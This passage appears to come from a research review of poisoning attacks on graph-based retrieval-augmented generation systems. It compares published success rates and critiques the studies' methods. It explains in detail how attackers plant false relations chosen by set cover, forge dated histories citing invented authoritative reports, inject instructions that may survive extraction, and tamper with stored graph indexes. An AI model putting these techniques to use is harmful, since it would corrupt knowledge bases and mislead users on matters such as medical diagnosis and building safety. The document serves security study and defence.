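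Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LogicPoison*, found that GraphRAG did not consistently protect against PoisonedRAG. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded more often on GraphRAG than on plain text RAG for HotpotQA (66.8% against 61.8%) but less often for MuSiQue (59.6% against 64.0%). Here an attack counts as successful if the correct answer is missing from the reply. When a language model judged the replies instead, the two MuSiQue rates were almost identical, at 77.6% and 77.8%.

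The three studies' results differ more for plain text than for graphs. On MuSiQue, PoisonedRAG's success rate against GraphRAG was 57.6% for Liang and colleagues, 53.6% for Chen and colleagues and 59.6% for Xiao and colleagues by string matching. The plain-text rates were 88.4%, 84.2% and 64.0% respectively. Xiao and colleagues retrieved ten items per question, so if they planted the usual five passages, genuine text would have filled at least half of the plain-text context, unlike in the original PoisonedRAG set-up. The apparent benefit of a graph may therefore depend partly on how much genuine text the plain-text baseline retrieves. However, the studies define success differently, so the similar GraphRAG rates could be a coincidence.

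### Whether planted instructions survive extraction

Chen and colleagues argue that extraction removes planted instructions, based on commands with no factual content, such as one to ignore all previous requirements and output an empty string. Xiao and colleagues also say in their introduction that GraphRAG's structure prevents prompt injection, because it retrieves entities and relations instead of raw text.

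Xiao and colleagues' own measurements contradict this. They tested 500 multi-hop questions from the 2WikiMultihopQA dataset and counted replies that lacked the correct answer. Their "naive attack" planted only a copy of the question.

| Answering model | Naive attack on GraphRAG | Prompt injection on GraphRAG |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.0% | 57.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 19.0% | 59.0% |

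A copied question contains no wrong answer, so the naive rate is probably close to the error rate without an attack, which Xiao and colleagues do not report. If so, injection caused about 40 more wrong answers per hundred questions. With GPT-4o-mini, injection did as well as PoisonedRAG, which succeeded on 58.6% of the same questions. On GFM-RAG, which uses a neural network to reason over the graph, injection was weaker but still reached 38.2%, compared with 18.8% for the naive attack.

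Xiao and colleagues suggest that the injected text interferes with extraction. A language model extracts the triples, and it may follow a command in the chunk it is reading, for example by recording a false relation or leaving out true ones. Such an attack could work without the command appearing in the finished graph.

The wording of the injected command could also matter. The earlier example, a command to output "Tim Cook" when asked about OpenAI's chief executive, names a person, a company and a position, so an extracting model could easily turn it into a relation between Cook and OpenAI. The command would then work as an ordinary false fact. Xiao and colleagues don't give the wording they injected, so their attack may have been closer to this example than to Chen and colleagues'.

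A third possibility is that the instruction reached the answering model verbatim. Local search allocates half of its context to original text, contrary to the claim that GraphRAG retrieves only entities and relations. A chunk containing only the command would probably not be retrieved, because no selected entity would lead to it. If an attacker put the same command next to a sentence about Stuxnet, a search that selected the Stuxnet node could retrieve the whole chunk. However, this explanation requires local search, and Xiao and colleagues describe Microsoft GraphRAG only as using global search, which answers from community summaries.

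Scoring may also explain some of the disagreement. Xiao and colleagues count an empty reply or a refusal as a success. Chen and colleagues also tested injection on GraphRAG and reported poor results, but they required the reply to support the attacker's answer. An instruction that mostly causes refusals could therefore score well in the first study and poorly in the second.

Extraction probably stops a command that names no entities and is alone in its chunk, unless the extracting model obeys it. An attacker can get around this by adding a relevant name. Researchers could tell the explanations apart by saving the extracted graph and final prompt for each attacked question, then repeating the test with the share of original text set to zero.

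## How a planted claim reaches community summaries and global answers

Local search does poorly on questions such as what a collection's main themes are, because no small set of entities contains the answer. Microsoft GraphRAG prepares for such questions by summarising the whole graph in advance, one group of entities at a time. A planted claim can also reach users through these summaries, though it can be lost at several points along the way.

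### Grouping entities into communities

Edge and colleagues group densely linked entities with the Leiden algorithm, which searches for a division of the graph with high modularity. Modularity is the share of edges inside communities minus the share expected by chance, given each node's degree. The system then runs Leiden again inside each community until none splits further. Each entity belongs to exactly one community at each level of the resulting hierarchy.

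Edge and colleagues tested four levels of communities in the graph of news articles. The top level had 55 communities and the lowest tested had 2,142, so the graph's 15,754 entities averaged about 286 per community at the top and seven at the bottom. The number of levels varies with the graph. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ReTAG*, rebuilt the index for the same collection with a different model and got seven levels, although the lowest four had similar numbers of communities (2,987 to 3,129).

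GraphRAG clusters only the largest connected part of the graph, according to *Core-based Hierarchies for Efficient GraphRAG* (Hossain and Sarıyüce, 2026). A planted relation between two entities with no link to that part would therefore belong to no community and could not appear in any summary. The false relation from Stuxnet to User Training avoids this problem if the rest of the collection already links Stuxnet to that part.

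A planted entity can also join a different community when the index is rebuilt. Hossain and Sarıyüce argue that sparse graphs can be divided in an enormous number of ways with nearly the same modularity, so a different random seed or a single extra edge can produce different communities. An entity with only one edge will usually stay with its neighbour, because Leiden is designed to keep communities connected. The choice is more arbitrary for an entity with one edge into each of two communities, so an attacker who links a planted entity to two topics cannot be sure which summary will mention it.

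### What fits into a summary

The system summarizes each of the lowest-level communities by filling a prompt with descriptions and giving it to a language model. It ranks the community's relations by the combined degree of their two entities, the same sum that local search uses. In that order, it adds the descriptions of both entities and of the relation, plus any extracted claims about them, until it reaches the token limit, which Edge and colleagues set at 8,000. The average community at the lowest level had only about seven entities, so most communities probably fit easily, and the ranking mattered mainly in unusually dense ones.

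Higher communities contain more text. If all the descriptions fit in the prompt, the system proceeds in the same way. If they don't, it replaces the descriptions from each sub-community with that sub-community's finished summary, starting with the longest set, until everything fits. A false relation in a small sub-community can therefore reach the higher prompt in full, while one in a large sub-community gets there only if the lower summary mentioned it.

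The model also selects what goes into each summary. The published prompt specifies a title, an overview, a severity rating and five to ten findings, with coverage of the entities' legal compliance, reputation and "noteworthy claims". A planted accusation against a company fits these instructions well, so it is probably more likely to be included than a false birthplace.

### How global search combines summaries

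Global search answers a question using the community summaries at one chosen level. The system shuffles the summaries and divides them into batches. For each batch, the model writes a partial answer and scores its helpfulness from 0 to 100. The system discards answers that score zero and adds the rest to a final prompt, highest score first, until the space runs out. The model then uses this prompt to write the answer that the user sees.

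The choice of level determines how much of the collection the model reads. The table shows the figures for the news articles, whose source text totals 1.7 million tokens. The last column is calculated from the 8,000-token limit.

| Level | Summaries | Total tokens | Share of source length | Minimum batches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 55 | 39,770 | 2.3% | 5 |
| Second | 555 | 352,641 | 20.7% | 45 |
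| Third | 1,797 | 980,898 | 57.4% | 123 |
| Fourth | 2,142 | 1,140,266 | 66.8% | 143 |

A planted claim is more likely to appear in the summaries at the fourth level, but its partial answer may have to compete with 142 others. If the claim reached the top level, it would have only a few competitors. The helpfulness score offers little protection, because the model rates how well a partial answer addresses the question, and a false statement can address it directly.

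Reading every summary for every question takes a lot of computation. Microsoft's *GraphRAG* post on dynamic community selection describes a method that needs less. A model starts at the top level and rates each summary's relevance to the question, and the system skips any summary that seems irrelevant, along with everything beneath it. On a collection of AP news stories, this reduced the number of second-level summaries used per question from about 1,500 to 470 on average.

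The change can help or hinder an attacker. If a higher-level summary leaves out a planted topic, the system may never reach the lower-level summary that contains it. But the search can also go deeper than a fixed level, which could bring up a false figure that a fixed-level search might miss. In one of Microsoft's examples, about vaccination trends, the deeper search reported that coverage among US kindergartners had fallen from 95.2% to 93.1%, figures that the fixed-level answer did not contain.

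### One planted relation, level by level

Suppose an attacker gets the false relation from Stuxnet to User Training into the graph. The numbers in this example are illustrative. Stuxnet has 30 edges and User Training has one, so the relation scores 31. Their community is unusually dense, with 50 relations. If each relation takes 200 tokens, including the descriptions of its entities, 40 of them fit into the prompt.

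Twenty other relations in the community involve Stuxnet, and each scores at least 31. Four relations between other entities also score higher than 31. The planted relation therefore ranks 25th at worst, and it fits. If the attacker had attached User Training to an obscure entity with three edges, the relation would have scored four and probably been among the ten left out. Linking a false relation to a prominent entity helps it enter a summary, even if it ranks last among that entity's relations.

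Suppose the model gives the false mitigation one sentence in a 700-token summary. One level up, the parent community has four sub-communities with 10,000, 9,000, 3,000 and 2,000 tokens of descriptions. The Stuxnet community is the largest, so the system first replaces its descriptions with its summary, which reduces the total from 24,000 tokens to 14,700. Doing the same for the second largest reduces it to 6,400, which fits. The planted relation is now one sentence among 6,400 tokens, which the model must condense into another 700-token summary. It might keep the sentence if the parent community is mostly about defences against malware and drop it if the community is mostly about the history of cyberattacks.

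Suppose users ask 1,000 global questions, 20 of them about defending against malware. If the parent summary keeps the claim and the operator searches that level, the model reads the claim while answering all 1,000 questions, but the claim is likely to affect only the 20 answers about malware. If the parent summary drops the claim, the model doesn't read it at that level, but would still read it for every question if the operator searched one level down.

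### Dilution, laundering and persistence

A claim is diluted when the model or the token limit leaves it out of higher-level summaries. Dilution also affects true statements. Kim and colleagues criticise general-purpose summaries because a model that has to cover many topics may omit important details in favour of general information. An operator who answers from the top level gets some protection from isolated falsehoods but loses those details. Dilution protects less against a claim that fits the main theme of its community, because the model is more likely to keep it.

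Laundering happens when a claim is kept but its source is no longer visible. In a community summary, the model supports each point by citing the numbers of entity and relation records. It lists at most five in a single reference and adds "+more" if there are others. In a global answer, it cites only the numbers of summaries. For instance, the answer about vaccination trends cites "Reports (1199)" for a statement about West Virginia. To find the original web page, a reader would have to go from the answer to the summary, then to a relation, a chunk of text and finally a document.

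Summarization could also turn a hedged rumour on the planted page into a flat statement before anyone asks a question. Edge and colleagues instruct the model to preserve words such as "may" when it writes answers, but give no such instruction for summaries.

If an operator deletes a planted page, the stored summaries based on it stay in use until the operator rebuilds the index. Systems that don't write summaries in advance avoid this problem. One is LazyGraphRAG, which needs no prior summarisation of the source data, according to Microsoft's *News & features* page. A planted page could still mislead it while the page remained in the collection.

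### Attacks do worse in global search

Chen and colleagues ran the same attacks on both search modes. Their own attack, KEPo, plants text in which an invented later development replaces the true fact. KEPo-Single treats each question separately, while KEPo-Multi also links the planted texts for related questions. The table gives targeted success rates on GraphRAG, with averages over MuSiQue and the sets of story and medical questions.

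| Attack | Average, global | Average, local | MuSiQue, global | MuSiQue, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 10.7% | 40.1% | 6.3% | 53.6% |
| CorruptRAG | 18.7% | 54.1% | 10.8% | 79.7% |
| Liang and colleagues' attack | 10.7% | 53.8% | 6.7% | 80.2% |
| KEPo-Single | 31.7% | 72.2% | 10.3% | 83.2% |
| KEPo-Multi | 33.1% | 73.1% | 10.7% | 83.9% |

Every attack did much worse in global search, and on MuSiQue none exceeded 11%. Planting five texts per question, compared with one for KEPo-Single, did not help PoisonedRAG. KEPo-Single still reached 41.6% on story questions and 43.3% on medical ones in global search, so summaries do not reliably remove a false claim written to fit the graph.

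Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to retrieval. Local search compares the question with individual entities and relations, so a planted entity that closely matches the question can rank high. Global search compares it with the summary of a whole community, and the planted text is too small a part of the community to dominate that comparison. They argue that KEPo does better because it ties the false claim to a genuine community, which the system would retrieve anyway.

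This explanation fits the software they tested, a simplified version called nano-GraphRAG, better than it fits Microsoft's original. nano-GraphRAG keeps only the highest-ranked summaries for each question, whereas the original reads all the summaries at the chosen level. In the original, low relevance would not keep a poisoned summary out of the first stage, but the claim could still be missing from the summary, or the partial answer based on that summary could score too low to reach the final prompt.

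Results from LightRAG also suggest that an attack's success depends on more than retrieval. On medical questions, KEPo's planted text was among the top ten retrieved items more often in global search (78.2%) than in local search (69.1%), yet the attack succeeded less often (42.5% against 57.4%), so something after retrieval must have weakened it. The overall gap in success between global and local search was also smaller in LightRAG, with KEPo-Single averaging 50.3% in global search and 65.3% in local search, so the size of the gap seems to depend heavily on the system.

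The low rates on MuSiQue could be partly because global search is bad at narrow factual questions. If the summaries omit the relevant fact, the system may give neither the right answer nor the attacker's. But KEPo-Single also succeeded on only 7.0% of the questions that the system answered correctly before the attack, so it seldom displaced a correct answer.

Xiao and colleagues report a 59.6% success rate for PoisonedRAG on MuSiQue, far above the 6.3% here, although they too describe global search. But their definition of success is looser and also counts replies where the summaries lacked the fact.

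### Changing the stored index directly

An attacker who can change the stored summaries, edges and scores after indexing can skip extraction and summarisation. Park, Le and Cooper (2026) assume this kind of access in *Hop-Decayed Influence*. Their attacker also has a representative set of users' questions and can query the graph database, but cannot read the original documents, rerun indexing or control the retriever and the answering model. An insider with write access to the database would fit this description. Park and colleagues note that some systems store summaries as plain files without a separate integrity check.

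The attacker first looks for entities that affect many questions. Each entity named in a question passes on influence that halves with every edge and stops after four:

influence of a node = sum of 0.5^distance over all the entities named in all the questions

An entity named in two questions gets a score of two from them. An entity two edges away from those named in eight questions also gets two, because each contributes a quarter. The attacker selects the highest-scoring nodes and applies one of three changes:

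- adding false associations to the text summaries connected with them,
- adding edges from them to unrelated entities, or
- lowering the stored scores of top-ranked nodes and raising those of middling ones.

Park and colleagues sampled 1,000 cases from each of two multi-hop test sets. A change succeeded if the system then gave any wrong answer to a question it had previously answered correctly. The table shows the best type of change for each combination.

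| System and test set | Best change | Success | PoisonedRAG | Liang and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft GraphRAG, HotpotQA | Edges | 91.7% | 80.7% | 85.6% |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, 2WikiMultihopQA | Edges | 88.2% | 80.4% | 88.7% |
| HippoRAG 2, HotpotQA | Edges | 88.2% | 81.5% | 86.3% |
| HippoRAG 2, 2WikiMultihopQA | Scores | 94.4% | 85.9% | 87.2% |

The extra access brought only a modest gain. Liang and colleagues' attack, which needs only planted text, did slightly better in one of the four cases. Changing summaries was also much less effective than changing edges on Microsoft GraphRAG, with success rates of 48.5% and 91.7% on HotpotQA. This fits poorly with the paper's explanation that corrupting one high-level summary affects every question that passes through its community.

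Park and colleagues present efficiency as the attack's main advantage, but some of their efficiency figures conflict. For Microsoft GraphRAG with HotpotQA, they report 300 changes and 4.57 affected questions per change, which would make 1,371 affected questions, more than the 1,000 sampled cases. The 300 changes amount to 4.7% of the stored structures, but elsewhere they report the same success rate for changing 0.1%, or about six changes. The success rates may still be sound, but the claim that each change affects several questions needs clearer evidence.

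The attack's changes would probably also be less persistent than planted text. The original documents stay clean, so a full rebuild should remove the false edges and scores. The same rebuild would extract the claim again from any planted page still in the collection.

### Random errors in graph-based summaries

Experiments with random errors are more reassuring. *A Training-Free Mixture-of-Agents Framework for Multi-Document Summarization* (Vuong Tuan, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) tests a component that extracts a graph from a set of documents, divides it into communities with the Leiden algorithm, summarises the five most important communities and combines the results. The component resembles GraphRAG's indexing stage, but it builds a new graph for each set of documents and keeps only relations that a language model gives a confidence of at least 0.6.

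The researchers injected random entities and incorrect relations at two levels of noise. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with one written by a person.

| Noise | False entities | False relations | Injected noise kept | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | – | 37.0 |
| Moderate | 20% | 30% | 0% | 36.8 |
| High | 40% | 50% | 0% | 36.5 |

Vuong Tuan and colleagues conclude that their system is robust, but the filters removed all the noise before it entered the graph. The experiment therefore tested the filters and revealed little about how errors spread through communities and summaries. ROUGE-1 would also detect poisoning poorly, because the reference summaries average about 264 words and replacing one correct name with a false one would barely change the score.

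A planned attack would be harder to filter than random errors. A random relation joins entities that are usually unrelated, and no sentence in the documents supports it, whereas an attacker plants a sentence that states the false relation outright. The system's prompt instructs the model to give high confidence to relations that the text makes explicit, so the planted relation should pass easily. An attacker can also choose a prominent entity and a claim relevant to users' questions, while random errors mostly fall elsewhere. In the KG-RAG experiments on WebQSP, random triples also did far less damage than chosen ones.

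This summariser marks relations where sources contradict each other and prompts the model to mention the disagreement in the final summary. This might help against a planned attack, because a planted falsehood could appear as one side of a dispute if the collection also contained the truth. Vuong Tuan and colleagues tested this feature only for its effect on summary quality.

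## Invented relations written to fit the graph

PoisonedRAG loses much of its effect on graph systems because its text resembles a question rather than a set of connected facts. Two attacks designed for graphs start from the facts instead. GragPoison, by Liang and colleagues, adds a false relation at a point that several answers depend on. KEPo, by Chen and colleagues, surrounds a false fact with an invented history that leads from the true fact to the false one. Both attacks only add text, which presents the false fact as a recent change.

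### One relation behind several answers

A shared relation is a single edge that several questions depend on, such as the edge from Stuxnet to DLL injection in the earlier example. If a false edge replaces it, searches for how to mitigate Stuxnet and how to detect it both continue from the wrong technique, and every genuine fact they then collect is about that technique. PoisonedRAG has no equivalent of a shared relation because each of its passages opens with a copy of one question.

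An edge farther from the question can be a more useful target because more questions may depend on it. Suppose an attacker targets four questions: how to mitigate Stuxnet, how to detect Stuxnet, and how to mitigate two other pieces of malware that also use DLL injection. Only the two Stuxnet questions depend on the edge from Stuxnet to DLL injection, while all three mitigation questions depend on the edge from DLL injection to its countermeasure, Behavior Prevention on Endpoint.

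GragPoison chooses between such edges with a greedy algorithm for set cover, the problem of covering every item in a list with as few sets as possible. The items are the target questions, and each relation covers the questions that depend on it. At every step, the attacker picks the relation that covers the most questions not yet covered. In the example, the attacker picks the countermeasure edge first, then the edge from Stuxnet to DLL injection for the one remaining question, so two false relations are enough for four questions. The greedy algorithm doesn't always find the smallest set of relations, but if no relation covers more than four questions, it picks at most about twice as many as necessary.

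The attacker has to know or guess which relations the answers depend on. An attacker who can see the graph can look them up. Otherwise, the attacker has to infer them from the questions and general knowledge of the subject, and the system may have extracted different relations.

### The competing relation and its supporters

Once the attacker has chosen a relation, GragPoison adds a competing relation with the same first entity and relation type but a different second entity. A hypothetical competing relation for Stuxnet is that the malware uses phishing. The planted text doesn't need to mention countermeasures if the collection already links phishing to User Training, because the system can follow the false edge to phishing and then the genuine edge to the wrong answer. The competing relation must lead to a different answer, however. If phishing and DLL injection had the same countermeasure,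 the system would still answer the mitigation question correctly.

On its own, the false claim that Stuxnet uses phishing would compete with every document that mentions DLL injection. GragPoison therefore presents the claim as a recent change, for instance by stating that newer versions of Stuxnet have abandoned DLL injection for phishing. The true and false claims no longer contradict each other, because they describe different periods.

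Such a story could also damage the true relation. The sentence about newer versions mentions both Stuxnet and DLL injection, so the extracting model may record a relation between them. Once the system merges this relation with the true one, the combined description might be that Stuxnet used DLL injection in the past.

Finally, the attacker writes supporting relations that connect the competing entity to other entities, such as invented campaigns or security reports. These raise the entity's degree, which helps determine how local search ranks relations, and give it a larger share of the text about its community. Five supporting relations would give a new entity six edges instead of one, well above the average in Edge and colleagues' news graph but still fewer than an established entity with forty.

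### How well GragPoison worked

Liang and colleagues tested GragPoison on the same four question sets as PoisonedRAG. The table shows success rates on Microsoft GraphRAG when the attacker used GPT-4o to write the GragPoison text.

| Questions | PoisonedRAG | GragPoison |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 57.6% | 89.2% |
| Geography | 59.3% | 76.1% |
| Medicine | 58.9% | 75.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 68.4% | 96.4% |

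GragPoison's success rate was 17 to 32 percentage points higher. As with the PoisonedRAG rates, it is unclear whether any wrong answer counts as a success or only the one the attacker wanted.

Each planted relation affected between 2.3 and 3.4 questions on average. That figure depends on the targets as much as on the attack. An attacker who wants to spoil a single answer gains nothing when one relation affects several questions, but one who targets a whole topic, such as a family of malware, may gain more.

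Sharing also reduced the amount of planted text, but by less than the paper's introduction claims. Liang and colleagues write in the introduction that GragPoison needs 68% less text, but in the abstract they write "less than 68%". Their results with GPT-4o fit the abstract better. In the best case, GragPoison used 104.7 tokens per question and the baseline used 154.2, so GragPoison needed 68% as much text, or 32% less. With Llama as the attacker's model, the figures were 74.8 and 179.7 tokens, a reduction of 58%. The reduction with GPT-4o is modest because every false relation also needs a story and supporters. With 2.3 to 3.4 questions per relation, 104.7 tokens per question is roughly 240 to 360 tokens per relation.

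Liang and colleagues also tested GragPoison with parts of the attack removed, in a setting where the attacker knows the graph. Supporting relations added 40 to 60 percentage points to the success rate. Since the full attack can't succeed more than 100% of the time, the competing relation and its story alone would have succeeded at most 60% of the time, about as often as PoisonedRAG. Most of GragPoison's advantage therefore seems to come from the supporting relations.

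It is less clear why the supporting relations help so much. Degree affects which relations fit into the prompt, but a low rank does no harm when they all fit. Supporting relations also add more text about the competing entity to the collection, give local search more planted entities to match with the question, and repeat the false claim in several ways. An experiment that added the same number of edges with no relevant content could separate the effect of degree from that of repetition.

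Removing the time ordering from the story caused an average drop of 18.3 points, more than removing any other part. Without that ordering, the false relation was an alternative to the true one instead of a later replacement for it.

### A similar attack without the time ordering

In the thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, Yingyan He (2026) adapted GragPoison to a collection of UK building guidance and left out the claim of recency. The planted texts attached a competing relation to an entity that also occurs in another part of the guidance, and described a conflicting scope of application. For comparison, the thesis also tested PoisonedRAG-style passages, each containing a copy of the question. Both attacks planted five passages per target.

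The adapted attack succeeded on 22 of 150 targets and the PoisonedRAG-style attack on 33. An attack counted as successful if, in at least two of three runs, the answer omitted the correct value, contained the attacker's value and was not a refusal. This strict definition partly explains why both rates are low. Under the adapted attack, about half of the individual answers omitted the correct value, but most of those did not contain the attacker's value either.

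This result doesn't refute the findings of Liang and colleagues, because the adapted attack lacked the time ordering they found so useful. But 22 out of 150 is only 15%, so the missing 18 points can't explain the whole difference. The scoring, the collection and the system (LightRAG, with its own ranking and original text in the prompt) probably matter too.

The adapted attack had no clear advantage on targets with shared entities either. Among 60 targets whose attacked entity was shared with another target in the same test, it succeeded on 9 and the PoisonedRAG-style attack on 11. Among the other 83 targets that both attacks could reach, it succeeded on 13 and the PoisonedRAG-style attack on 20. The gap was smaller where entities were shared, as the theory behind GragPoison would predict, but there were too few successes to tell whether sharing made the difference.

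### KEPo's forged history

KEPo doesn't look for shared relations. The attacker starts with one question and asks the target system for its answer, which supplies an anchor fact that the collection probably contains. The attacker then has a language model write a short text in chronological order:

1. An invented earlier state introduces the topic in a neutral tone and names two or three relevant entities.
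2. The text acknowledges the anchor fact as what people believed at one time.
3. A path of change explains why that fact now looks outdated or incomplete.
4. The false fact comes last, with a later date and an authoritative source.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a question about how doctors diagnose rectal cancer and monitor patients after treatment. The genuine guidelines recommend MRI, CT scans and endoscopy, among other methods. The planted text begins with researchers exploring PET scans in the early 2000s. It says that MRI and colonoscopy "have been standard practices", but mentions recent studies that found them limited. It ends with a "2024 International Oncology Report" that favours PET scans and genetic profiling for diagnosis and stool DNA tests for follow-up.

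In only three sentences, the text links the false methods to the disease, the established methods and an apparent authority. It is also somewhat plausible because the genuine guidelines advise testing every rectal tumour for certain gene mutations, though to guide treatment. Under the published instructions, the model should not mention the wrong answer when describing the invented earlier state, but this example mentions PET scans in its first sentence, which gives the false answer a history as well as a recent endorsement.

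The anchor may be easier to find in the experiments than in practice. The published prompts include a field for the correct answer. If the researchers filled this field with answers from the test set, the attacker had a reliable anchor even for questions the system would have got wrong.

KEPo-Multi attacks several targets at once by linking the planted texts to each other. It selects the pairs of attacker-chosen answers whose embeddings are most similar. It then extracts a small graph from each text, finds the node with the most edges, and has a language model invent relations between these central nodes. This is meant to create a larger poisoned community whose parts support one another. Unlike GragPoison, KEPo-Multi needs a separate text for every question, as well as the links.

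The links added little. In local search, KEPo-Multi beat the single-question version by an average of 0.9 percentage points on GraphRAG and 1.7 on LightRAG. The success rate rose more slowly once the attacker linked more than five texts and fell slightly at eight, which Chen and colleagues attribute to weaker connections between the topics.

### What the perplexity argument proves

Chen and colleagues give a mathematical reason why a forged history should work better than a bare falsehood. It relies on conditional perplexity, which measures how surprising a text Y is to a language model that has already read a text X:

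conditional perplexity = p(Y | X)^(−1 / number of tokens in Y)

Here p(Y | X) is the probability the model gives to all of Y after X. If Y has two tokens with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, Y has a probability of 1/16 and a perplexity of 4. This means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

Chen and colleagues argue that the path of change and the false fact together have a lower perplexity, given the true fact, than the false fact has alone. If the path and the false fact are equally long, the definition gives

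perplexity of both together = √(perplexity of the path × perplexity of the false fact after the path)

Chen and colleagues then assume that the false fact has a probability close to one given the path, and that the path itself is more probable than the false fact would be without it. Their conclusion follows from these assumptions, but the derivation doesn't establish either of them, and they report no measurements of perplexity. A probability close to one is also implausible for a passage of about 40 words that names an invented report. Even if the model assigned every token a probability of 90%, a passage of 50 tokens would have a probability of about half a percent.

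The conclusion can hold without that assumption, but it would then be little evidence of whether the false fact is believable. Suppose the false fact has a perplexity of 20 with or without the path, and the path is bland text of the same length with a perplexity of 5. Together they have a perplexity of √(20 × 5), or 10. Any equally bland padding would halve the average in this way, because it makes half of the text predictable and leaves the false fact as surprising as before.

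Microsoft GraphRAG ranks material using embeddings and the number of edges, neither of which involves perplexity. Low-perplexity text might be easier to extract or more convincing to the answering model, but that would need testing. A simpler explanation for KEPo's success is that its text names the right entities, states clear relations between them and indicates which of two conflicting facts to use.

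### KEPo compared with GragPoison

In local search, KEPo's advantage over GragPoison depends heavily on the questions, as these targeted success rates show.

| System and questions | GragPoison | KEPo-Single | KEPo-Multi |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRAG, stories | 52.4% | 70.3% | 71.2% |
| GraphRAG, medicine | 28.7% | 63.2% | 64.3% |
| GraphRAG, MuSiQue | 80.2% | 83.2% | 83.9% |
| LightRAG, stories | 41.4% | 63.3% | 65.1% |
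| LightRAG, medicine | 29.7% | 57.4% | 58.6% |
| LightRAG, MuSiQue | 76.3% | 75.1% | 77.2% |

KEPo did far better than GragPoison on the medical questions and clearly better on the stories, but the two attacks were almost equal on MuSiQue. On HippoRAG 2, which has no separate local search, KEPo-Single averaged 61.7% and GragPoison 46.9%.

The comparison probably understates how effective GragPoison is. Its code was not public, so Chen and colleagues rebuilt it from the paper, and they planted only one text per target. GragPoison relies on supporting relations and works slightly better when the attacker spreads them across chunks, which is harder with a single text. In the original experiments it reached 89.2% on MuSiQue, above KEPo's rate here, but the two figures are hard to compare because the scoring and software differed. The near tie on MuSiQue is therefore weak evidence that KEPo is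 the stronger attack, and the medical results are better evidence.

On GraphRAG's story questions, KEPo's success rose quickly as its text grew longer, more slowly after about 100 words, and hardly at all beyond 120. Chen and colleagues explain that a text of fewer than 60 words can't describe both the true fact and the false one well enough to connect them.

This complicates their test of the history itself, which they ran on LightRAG's story questions. In local search, removing the path from the invented earlier state to the true fact cut success from 63.3% to 45.4%, and removing the path from the true fact to the false one cut it to 46.5%. Without either, success was 36.6%, almost the same as PoisonedRAG's 36.8%. But the reduced versions may have been shorter. The prompts ask for 15 to 25 words on the earlier state, 20 to 30 on the change and 40 on the false fact. Removing the first two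 would leave about 40 words, well within the range where short length alone seems to reduce success. A fair test would replace the removed parts with equally long text about the same entities but without the chronology.

An attacker can use a fairly small model to write the text. KEPo succeeded on 60.5% of LightRAG's story questions in local search with Qwen3-14B, compared with 63.3% with GPT-4o.

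### When a newer claim should replace an older one

GragPoison and KEPo both depend on the answering model accepting the latest dated claim as the current truth. Models may do this partly because they prefer recent dates. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, had seven language models from 2023 and 2024 rank passages by relevance. They then added invented publication dates, giving the oldest to the passages each model had ranked highest, and repeated the ranking. With every model, the top ten passages became newer, by an average of 0.8 to 4.8 years.

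Any reshuffling would have made the top ten newer, because those passages started with the oldest dates. But passages ranked 11 to 20 also became newer in most cases, which reshuffling wouldn't guarantee. In a separate test, Fang and colleagues used pairs of passages that people had judged equally relevant. They dated the passage a model preferred 1980 and the other 2025, which reversed up to 25% of preferences on average.

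Larger models were less sensitive to the dates, but they were no better protected against KEPo. Chen and colleagues tried four answering models in LightRAG, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4, and the attack's success rate on story questions in local search stayed between 62.9% and 64.0%. The difference may be that KEPo's text not only adds a date but also states outright that the older fact no longer holds. The model's mistake is to trust the planted source, because a careful reader who trusted both sources would also accept the new fact, since the sources agree about the past and only one describes the present.

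Accepting the newest claim is often the right policy. Yingyan He added a genuine 2026 amendment to the building guidance and asked 20 questions whose answers depend on it. The system answered 3 correctly without the amendment and 16 with it. Officeholders, prices and software versions also change, so a system that always preferred the older statement would soon be out of date.

The policy is reasonable only if the fact can change and the source is able to know about the change or make it. KEPo's story questions fail the first requirement because they draw on little-known fiction from before the twentieth century, and a report from 2024 cannot change the events in it. KEPo-Single still succeeded on 70.3% of them in GraphRAG's local search. However, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 51.5% without claiming that anything had changed, so much of KEPo-Single's success may come from models accepting retrieved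 claims in general.

The rectal cancer example fails the second requirement. Medical advice does change, but a new report replaces a guideline only if the body that issued the guideline adopts the report's findings. A single new study has even less authority, because researchers weigh it against earlier evidence.

False amendments to building rules are harder to recognise because genuine amendments do change the rules. The thesis tested three invented notices from 2026, one of which lowered the required height of guarding at roof edges from 1,100 to 1,000 millimetres. The researcher asked about each notice three times on each of two versions of the collection, one of which contained genuine amendments. All 18 answers gave the false value as current.

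None of the 18 counted as a success under the thesis's strict definition. The answers still contained the correct value but described it as superseded, and the scoring marked many of them correct. A test that only checks whether the right value appears can therefore miss an attack that presents that value as outdated. Chen and colleagues' judge is better suited to such attacks because it checks whether the reply supports the attacker's answer.

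Even a genuine document can mislead a system that prefers the newest text, because authorities often publish a rule before it takes effect. The thesis tested the system on provisions that real amendments would change eighteen days later. With each of the two larger collections, which contained the amendments, the system presented a future rule as current in one of five cases.

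## Altering existing text to break the graph's links

An attacker who can edit existing documents can damage the links between true statements, whereas GragPoison and KEPo add false statements and leave the original text alone. Suppose a page states that Stuxnet uses DLL injection, and an attacker changes "Stuxnet" in that sentence to "the worm". The sentence is still true and readers will understand it, but the extracting model may record the relation under a new entity called "the worm", which exact matching will not merge with Stuxnet. A search that starts from Stuxnet may then find no route to DLL injection or its countermeasure.

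A multi-hop answer depends on every link in a chain, and a single sentence may be the only source of a link, so an attacker can break the chain by altering existing text without adding a document. The attacker needs permission to edit a page that the system already uses, and the edit has to survive until the operator rebuilds the index. The attacker also has less control over the outcome, because a broken link can hide the right answer but doesn't supply a particular wrong one.

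### Rewriting the passages around one entity

Wen and colleagues describe two attacks that edit existing text. In their targeted attack, a language model rewrites passages to change their facts or tone, so the attack mostly plants falsehoods. It uses the graph's links only to choose which passages to rewrite.

The attacker picks an entity from the question and scores every community that contains it:

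vulnerability = (1 + degree) × (1 + betweenness) ÷ log(1 + length of the community summary)

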